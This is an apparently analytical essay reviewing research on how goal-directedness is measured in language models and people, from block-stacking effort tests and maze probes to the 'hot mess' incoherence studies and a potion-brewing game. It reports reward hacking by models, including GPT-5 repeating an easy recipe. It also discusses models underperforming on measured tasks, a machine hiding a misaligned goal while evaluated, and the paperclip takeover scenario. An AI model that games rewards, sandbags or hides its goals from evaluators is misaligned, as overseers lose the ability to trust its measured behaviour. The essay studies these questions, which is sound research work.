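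The larger task's longer text doesn't fully explain this. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves. The models also ranked fairly similarly across tasks, and their ranking mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, a test much like those psychologists use to measure persistence in people.

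It is open to interpretation how serious the shortfall was. *GDM paper*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that the best two models scored over 95%, so the test had little room left to detect improvement. It also notes that the method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts. The estimates of capability depend on the models trying hard at each part. If a model also put in less effort when measuring a single block, the researchers would have underestimated its ability and given it too high a score for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assume that shorter tasks demand less goal-directedness, which is plausible but hard to check separately.

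They also varied the instructions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. But encouragement didn't bring it close to what its abilities allowed. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried ten such messages on five models and a wider range of tasks. Discouraging messages reliably reduced effort and quality, while promises of money, threats and encouragement had mixed effects.

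It isn't clear that the discouraged models were less goal-directed. A model that is told "there is no point in trying hard" may treat it as a sign of how much work the user wants. If so, it is pursuing a revised goal quite well, and an evaluator who scores it against the original goal will wrongly conclude that it is less goal-directed.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a more general version of this problem. They score models only against the goal in the prompt, not against other goals the models may have. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with taking forty measurements of a toy block. They compare this to how people and animals always trade off an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. They argue that it is still useful to know how motivated a model is to pursue its given goal. That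 is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use the model, but it would be a harsh way to judge Clare, because her dinners with Dev would count only as a failure to use her full capacity for exercise.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) instead measures a system's propensities, or behavioral tendencies, alongside its capabilities. It adapts the statistical models that examiners use to compare a student's ability with a question's difficulty, and finds that propensities and capabilities together predict performance better than capabilities alone. But a strong tendency isn't necessarily a goal, and whether it helps depends on the task someone has set.

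### Looking inside

An agent can also fail because it misunderstands its surroundings, as many people did in the magic carpet game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose inner workings anyone can inspect, to reach a goal square in mazes of various sizes. The model received the whole maze as text.

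The agent made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the route and not to superficial features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked the key up in 17% of attempts. Three quarters of its wrong moves in these mazes were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the useless key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. One could call this a distraction from its goal or a second goal that nobody assigned, and its moves don't show which description is better.

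To find out how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained *probes*, small programs that learn to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes reconstructed a rough map, identifying about 70% of the squares correctly. The map usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but showed the walls much less precisely.

The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against the reconstruction of its own map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

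This is a fairer test than scoring the model only against the real maze, but the figure should be read cautiously. The model has only four moves, and two of them may be equally good, so some mistakes will look correct on an inaccurate map by chance. The probes may also have misread the model. Overall, its moves matched the real maze better than they matched the reconstructed maps, unless the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal. Changing the activity in a single layer didn't change what the model did, so the researchers couldn't show that it was using the information their probes had found.

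Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of cause and effect in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four small programming jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They then studied the model's *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier text to the point the model has reached. They identified 122 heads whose output showed which job the model was about to do, usually before it had written any code for that job.

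When the researchers copied this output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually did the same job there, in different code. In another experiment, they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read in the list of jobs, and the model then did the job from the substituted list about 94% of the time.

The model doesn't seem to maintain its goal while it works. It repeatedly rereads its instructions, compares them with what it has written, and works out what is left to do. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that whether this counts as having a goal depends on the theory of goals. Some philosophers and psychologists think a goal must be a single state that lasts until the agent achieves it, and by that standard the model has none. Others, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, require only that the agent represent the goal whenever the goal affects its behaviour, and the model meets that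 condition.

The second view seems more sensible. A shopper who rereads her list in every aisle is pursuing the items on it as much as someone who has memorised them. But the researchers had written the list of jobs, so they knew what to look for. Their experiments are good evidence that an assigned goal was guiding the model, though they would help much less in finding a goal that nobody had written down.

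### Is there anything there to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

In one example, the mouse lives in a grid with no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so the prediction score can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. But the score is meant to measure evidence, and nothing a mouse does in that grid is evidence of whether it wants cheese. In another example, two mice compete, and each has to work out whether the other is bluffing. The calculations soon become unmanageable, which is a serious practical problem, but a quantity can be objective and still be very hard to calculate.

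Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. We could also ask whether it would still run if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow, or whether it would settle for part of it. Further experiments could answer some of these questions, but each answer makes a more specific question possible. The evaluator has to stop refining the goal at some point, and the score may depend on that choice, as it did when the computer selected a narrower goal area.

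Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the agent would settle this. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its internal settings. The programs did no better than chance. Different networks can achieve the same goal in different ways, so they may share no common sign of it. Sen Sharma and colleagues had much more success, but they studied one model's activity as it worked, and they knew its possible goals.

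A goal may also depend on things outside the agent. A mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow could still be looking for cheese. An astronaut could be flying to Venus while believing she is going to the Evening Star, which is the same planet. Someone who could read her thoughts but knew no astronomy wouldn't learn from them that her destination was Venus.

These cases reflect a tension in using Dennett's intentional stance to measure goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise the stance as roughly the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways. If so, a score measures how well one description fits a system, and another description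 might fit equally well.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this to agency in general. They argue that we can decide whether something is an agent only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of four choices:

- Where does the agent end and its surroundings begin? If Clare relies on her phone to tell her when Dev is free, we could treat the phone as part of the planner or as part of her environment.
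- What causes its actions? A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks a wall over. In less obvious cases, the answer can depend on which variables we include.
- What counts as pursuing a goal? A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
- What counts as adapting? Clare goes to different places on different evenings, but the rule she follows never changes.

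Clare's score depends heavily on the choice of variables. An evaluator who recorded where she went but not whether Dev was free would see her go to the gym and the restaurant equally often. The prediction score would then be 0 for *every* goal, including the one for which she just received full marks. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) draws the strong conclusion that goal-directed behaviour doesn't exist until we define our variables in a way that brings goals into existence.

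Abel and colleagues are right that the evaluator has to make these choices, but they go too far in calling them arbitrary. Leaving out Dev's diary is a worse choice than including it, because the diary contains the fact that explains Clare's evenings. They mention that one could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains, in the spirit of Dennett, and leave open which principle is best. Choosing by prediction would rule out many silly frames but wouldn't single out one goal, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that opposite goals can fit the same behaviour.

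### Sixty miles an hour

A defender of these measures can reply that a score relative to a declared goal is still a fact. A car may be moving at 60 miles an hour relative to the road and 0 relative to the lorry beside it, and both speeds are facts. Similarly, once an evaluator has declared the goal, the variables and the agent's options, anyone can check that Clare scores 0 for the gym.

This seems right, and it answers the claim that objective measurement is impossible, as long as people report the frame along with the score. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept such measures as practical tools if researchers are open about their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. An engineer who wants to know whether a model is trying to complete the task she gave it has already chosen the goal, and for a good reason.

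The reply doesn't settle whether the declared goal applies to Clare. The police measure a car's speed relative to the road because the speed limit is set relative to the road, and drivers know this when they set off. Clare's score of 0 for the gym is more like judging the woman crossing the square by the bishop's rules. The score describes what Clare did but doesn't show that she got anything wrong.

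Searching for the highest-scoring goal wouldn't settle this either, because several goals can tie. Clare would also get 0.69 for "keep Dev from eating alone, and otherwise avoid paying for a restaurant", which suggests pity and thrift instead of pleasure in his company.

Some theorists would look for a goal that belongs to the agent regardless of what the evaluator declares. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), a machine's designer usually gives it a goal, whereas a living system generates its own most basic goal, staying in existence. This might explain why it seems more natural to attribute goals to a mouse than to a thermostat. But the goal of staying in existence doesn't help much in Clare's case, because she will survive either way.

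To calculate a person's capability score, an evaluator also has to decide what that person is able to do. Suppose a typist manages 30 words a minute, her top speed with two fingers. Hitting keys at random produces no words. If her capability is what she can do today, she scores 30/30, or 1. But if she could reach 60 words a minute after a few weeks with a typing tutor, and we count that as her capability, she scores 0.5. Salamon's complaint is about the tutor the typist never tried, and the score of 1 doesn't reflect it.

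## What do judgements of human goal pursuit show about artificial agents?

People who worry about advanced AI often picture a machine that pursues one goal relentlessly. In the standard example, a company tells a powerful system to make as many paperclips as possible, and the system overthrows governments to make more. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubts that intelligence leads to such single-mindedness. He points out that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals, change them and sabotage themselves. Smart machines may therefore behave the same way.

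This argument predicts how machines will behave from a judgement of how people pursue goals. If that judgement is unfair or unclear, the prediction is too.

### Sixty entities

To test his idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked four scientists he knew to list machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments, and together they named 60. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The raters all had PhDs or were working towards them, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis.

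The first group had to judge capability and ignore how effectively each entity used it. The second group received one question in three versions:

- How well can we explain what the entity does as an attempt to "optimize a single fixed utility function"?
- How closely does its behaviour match goals that are coherent and consistent with one another?
- "To what degree is the entity not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior?"

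One group ranked living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and the other group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Models also ranked as much less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the inverse relation between the two is too strong for this disagreement to explain, but he says the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the question measured. He calls the survey a pilot.

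He also suggests that raters may have rated cleverer creatures as less coherent because they couldn't follow what those creatures were doing. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of its actions.

Critics of the survey suspected that the raters were scoring simplicity. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever, however dry it gets. A rat would probably learn to use the lever, and so would be better at pursuing water. But the oak can easily seem more coherent than the rat, because a short description covers nearly everything an oak does.

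The three versions of the question may also have different answers. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post about a follow-up to the survey, observes that the first two suggest an agent that wants something specific, so a thermostat does well on them and Google does badly. The third asks whether parts of the agent work against one another, as in someone who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment. A woman with forty unrelated hobbies that don't interfere with each other might do badly on the first version and well on the third.

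The organisations also raise a statistical problem. An organisation can become prominent by being clever or by being single-minded, and people seldom hear of those that are neither. Among prominent organisations, the less clever will therefore tend to be more single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally.

### Splitting up a model's mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements, at least for machines. Their team included Sohl-Dickstein. They gave a model the same task many times and asked whether it kept going wrong in the same way. For answers that are numbers, the calculation is

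error = bias² + variance.

The error is the average squared distance between the answers and the target. The bias is the distance between the average answer and the target, and the variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from their spread. (For multiple-choice questions they used a similar split based on probabilities.)

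The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025, and ran each task at least 30 times. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

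The clearest trend was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, the longer ones were still more incoherent, though about as successful.

The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, larger models' errors were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size in most of the model families tested, though the trend was noisy. In the imitation task, as networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

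Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a goal the machine was not trained to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

According to the LessWrong post, this isn't what most people mean by "incoherent". A model's error-incoherence can rise even as its behavior becomes steadier. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a large one has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1.5. The large model has higher error-incoherence (0.75 rather than 0.2), even though it is less erratic and its total error is lower (2 rather than 10). By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

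The post also argues that the small networks in the imitation task were biased because they lacked ability, so we can learn little from their errors about machines that have the wrong goal. A commenter adds that good players of many games vary their moves deliberately. A poker player who always bluffed with the same cards would soon lose money, but a measure that treats variation as noise would count a skilled player's varied bluffs as disorder.

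A reply from the paper's side accepted some of this, conceding that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. It also pointed out that the experiments hadn't covered other kinds of coherence, such as whether the mistakes within a single attempt are related.

Another commenter defended the paper's relevance, arguing that a highly competent machine with the wrong goal should usually err in the same direction, so varied errors are some evidence that a model isn't such a machine. This seems right, but the commenter also called the evidence extremely weak. As the post's author points out, a machine hiding its goal could look friendly, and just as incoherent, for as long as anyone was measuring it.

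### Four swims or six

Error-incoherence also depends on the target. Suppose Mei swims four times in half of the months and six times in the other half. Her average is 5 swims a month and her variance is 1.

| Target for each month | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 swims | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 6 swims | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 swims | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

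Mei gets the highest possible "hot mess" score if her target is five, but looks like someone steadily pursuing the wrong goal if it is eight, even though she swims exactly as often in both cases. Her doctor may have chosen the eight, and Mei may never have wanted to swim more than about once a week.

Bias can only be measured against a target, so Hägele and colleagues mostly chose tasks with an obvious one. A science question has a correct answer, and repaired software either passes its tests or doesn't. When models answered the safety questions in their own words, the researchers measured only how much the answers varied. These precautions are sensible, but they mean the method works best where nobody disputes the goal. We can't use it to find out whether a machine has a goal or what that goal is.

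The method also relies on repeating the same situation. Mei may swim six times in months when her children are at school and four times in the holidays, in which case her variation isn't disorder. A researcher can ask a model the same question thirty times without it remembering the earlier attempts, but can't make Mei repeat a month. It is therefore hard to check the survey's results about people with the method that replaced the survey for machines.

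### Will machines be as disorderly as people?

Even if people are disorderly, we would need much more argument to conclude that intelligent machines will be too. We should first discount some of the apparent disorder, since Priya's missed gym sessions and Nadia's changing fruit baskets looked much less foolish once the evaluator knew about the family dinners and the guests. The two-finger typist and Lionhearted's unwritten book are harder to excuse, so some disorder probably remains.

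That remaining disorder may have causes that machines don't share, such as hunger and tiredness, which change what people want over the course of a day. But language models have their own sources of disorder, including random sampling, and Sohl-Dickstein observes that their strange behaviour often depends on minor details of how someone phrased the request.

Developers also have strong reasons to reduce the kinds of disorder that stop a machine from finishing its work, whereas nobody has bred people to stick to their plans. Commenters on the LessWrong post point out that AI companies want systems that can carry out long tasks, and that they measure progress partly by the length of the tasks a system can manage.

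Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect disorder anyway. They regard a language model as a system that moves from state to state as it produces text, and point out that a system of this kind picked at random would have zero chance of steadily optimising one fixed thing. But according to a passage in the LessWrong post, the chance of picking one that writes grammatical English would also be zero, and developers have trained plenty of those. Hägele and colleagues' argument shows that order won't appear by luck, but not that training won't produce it.

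Getting better at long tasks needn't give a machine one overriding goal. One commenter observes that people get better at their various projects without those projects all contributing to a larger one. A machine might likewise be very orderly within each task but have no goal that unites them.

Humans show that considerable intelligence can coexist with considerable disorder in pursuing goals. But we can't learn from humans how common this combination will be among machines, so it is better to study the machines themselves.

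### Amoebas and bleach

Sohl-Dickstein thinks his results should make us less worried that a machine will threaten humanity by relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal, but he still expects accidents. He is more cautious than someone who reasons that, since people have managed quite successfully with conflicting goals and poor follow-through, a disorderly machine might do no great harm either.

Critics answered that less coherent agents often overpower more coherent ones. A man who pours bleach down his drain may kill a great many amoebas, even if he is far less single-minded than they are. A parliament whose members work against one another can still pass laws that everyone else must obey.

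Human success is therefore a poor reason to think that disorder is harmless. It shows that a disordered agent can still become powerful, which should worry anyone weaker than that agent.

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges this possibility. He suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. Suppose one agent has 10 units of capability and applies 90% of them coherently, while another has 1,000 units and applies 20%. The first has an effective capability of 9 and the second has 200. Growing disorder would be reassuring only if we knew that coherence falls fast enough to cancel the growth in capability. The survey can't show that because it only ranked entities.

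The argument from human success also leaves out the reason people's mistakes usually do little harm, which is that little depends on them. A man who drives to his office on a Saturday by mistake loses twenty minutes. If he ran a power station, a similar mistake could be dangerous, and we would want someone to check his work.

Joe Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, describes in more detail what disorder in a capable agent might look like. An agent with *clean* goal-directedness has a goal in one part of its mind and general machinery for pursuing goals in another, so someone could in principle replace the goal without changing the machinery. In an agent with *messy* goal-directedness, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of impulses, habits and rules of thumb, and it is hard to separate the goals from the abilities.

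Carlsmith places people somewhere in the middle. People can usually work out how to do an unfamiliar task once it is described to them, which suggests fairly general machinery. But someone may not want a biscuit until she walks past the jar and notices she is reaching into it. A bond trader may do better by instinct than by calculation, and then do badly when he moves to a market where his instincts are wrong.

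One of Carlsmith's examples is a pair of equally strong and clever workers on a factory farm. Fred loves the work for its own sake. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Bob tries hard to do the job well, but the compassion behind his goal will probably make him worse at it than Fred, because the animals' distress upsets him and he can't bring himself to handle them roughly.

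This bears on whether anyone can discover an agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann described a policy as the product of a reward and a planner, and we can always describe Bob's behavior that way. But if Bob's mind isn't divided like that, looking inside it won't reveal which division is true. The same may be true of a language model. Carlsmith thinks that picturing advanced AI too much like an ideal maximiser is one of the likelier ways the whole discussion of AI safety could be mistaken.

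He doesn't treat messiness as a safeguard, however. He says it is quite compatible with seeking power, and his evidence is human beings.

### If people fail the test

People are also our clearest examples of agents. If they fail a test of goal-directedness, one might conclude that the test has nothing to do with agency.

If people fail a test of agency, that is a good argument against requiring agents to pass it. In the Dutch experiment with red and blue accounts, fewer than a quarter of participants were perfectly consistent, and nobody doubts that the rest are agents. Perfect consistency therefore isn't necessary for agency, and Shah's twitching robot shows that it isn't sufficient either.

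A test can be useful even if most people do badly on it. Half of all learner drivers might fail their driving test, and it could still be a good test of driving. Many measures of goal-directedness also come in degrees. The block-stacking tests, for example, compare what an agent achieves with what its abilities allow. An agent that scores 0.7 achieves less than it could, but it is still an agent. Similarly, someone who has lost money to a money pump will usually agree that something went wrong without doubting that he is an agent.

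The argument also assumes that the people really failed. Many players of the original two-stage task seemed not to plan ahead, but they had probably misunderstood how the task worked. Others may do badly on a test because they want something other than points. A low score in either case doesn't show that the agent lacks what the test was meant to measure.

We have to make the same allowances for machines that we make for people. If a person who leaves a job unfinished is still an agent, then leaving a job unfinished can't by itself show that a model isn't one. It can't show that the model is one either, since an object that isn't an agent, such as a rock, would also fail to finish the job.

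### The same exam for both

Evaluators often forget to make these allowances. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, Buckner (2021) calls it *anthropofabulation* to score other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Critics of deep neural networks, the technology behind modern language models, complain that nobody can see how the networks reach their decisions, and that they "reward-hack", collecting points without solving the real problem. Buckner answers that human decisions are opaque too, and that people are notorious reward-hackers. For example, a student might choose the easiest course to protect her average. A fair evaluation would compare a reward-hacking machine with real students rather than with an imaginary student who cares only about learning.

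Salamon's critics could make the same complaint on behalf of people. Her comedian does badly when measured against someone who compares every method, tracks his results and never wastes an evening, but such people are rare.

A comparison can also be unfair because the two sides were tested under different conditions. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes an experiment in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did at least as well as the people.

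Recent guidance tries to prevent such mismatches. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the test, how well they did, how uncertain those figures are, and how the human test differed from the model's. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) urges researchers to specify which aspects of human behaviour a model is supposed to match. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and machines the same instructions, tools and answer format, and comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school or the equivalent.

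The choice of sample can change the result. Younger and better-educated participants were more consistent in the Dutch experiment, so a model might be more consistent than one group of people but less consistent than another. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the people sampled and the tasks tested. It favours reporting where a machine falls in the whole range of human performance rather than whether it beats an average.

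Identical instructions don't guarantee that humans and artificial agents will pursue the same goal. Millière and Rathkopf mention the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal may recognise itself but fail because the mark doesn't bother it. A bored participant may fail a planning test for a similar reason, and following the guidance would produce an accurate record of the failure without showing its cause.

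### Six potions

Most researchers who compare people and models avoid this problem by assigning a goal and hoping that everybody adopts it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and models choose their own goals. Playing apprentice alchemists, they picked one of six potions on each of 144 turns, tried to brew it by adding two or four ingredients in the right order, and then found out whether it had worked.

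Afterwards, the players took a surprise test on the recipes for all six potions. The human players received no extra money or course credit for learning the recipes.

The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. Other researchers had trained one of the models, Centaur, to imitate people in psychology experiments.

| Player | Brewed the potion they chose | Score on the surprise test | Chose the same potion as last time |
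|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

People failed at goals they had chosen themselves 60% of the time, while GPT-5 failed only 13% of the time. By the usual way of counting, the people were much worse at pursuing goals.

The people failed so often partly because they kept choosing potions they didn't yet know how to make. GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked, usually an easy one, and brewed it over and over. Its median score on the surprise test was 17%, which is what a player who knew one recipe out of six would get. The people's choices were about as varied as an even spread over five potions, while GPT-5's were hardly more varied than always choosing one.

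Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as a kind of reward hacking. That description is fair if the point of the game was to learn the recipes, but the test was a surprise, so every player was scored by a standard that none of them had adopted. Someone who wanted to leave the laboratory with as many full flasks as possible would defend GPT-5 and criticise the people.

Some of the results don't depend on which standard we choose. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than people at both brewing and learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at both, and in every run it favoured the first potion on the list. It kept choosing the same potion without finding out how to make it, which is hard to defend as a way of pursuing either goal. But its brewing success rose from 7% to 45% when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves and kept the puzzle's structure the same. Claude was evidently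 capable of more than its first score suggested, as were the players who did better once the two-stage task had flying carpets in it.

The researchers checked some other explanations. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its brewing success to 99%, but its test score only to 32%. Telling models to behave like the students in the original study made little consistent difference. The conclusions held when a later model, GPT-5.4, played the game on a screen as the people had. People's play also varied much more than most models' play did from run to run, so even a model that matched the human average would have missed most of the ways people played. Molinaro and colleagues add that it isn't always desirable for a model to choose goals as people do.

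None of this shows whether GPT-5 had a goal of filling flasks or just tended to repeat whatever had worked. One way to find out would be to announce the test in advance. If GPT-5 then started practising the other recipes, its earlier repetition would look more like a sensible response to a game in which only the current potion seemed to matter. If it kept brewing the same potion, the repetition would look more like a habit, although a player who only wanted full flasks would do the same.
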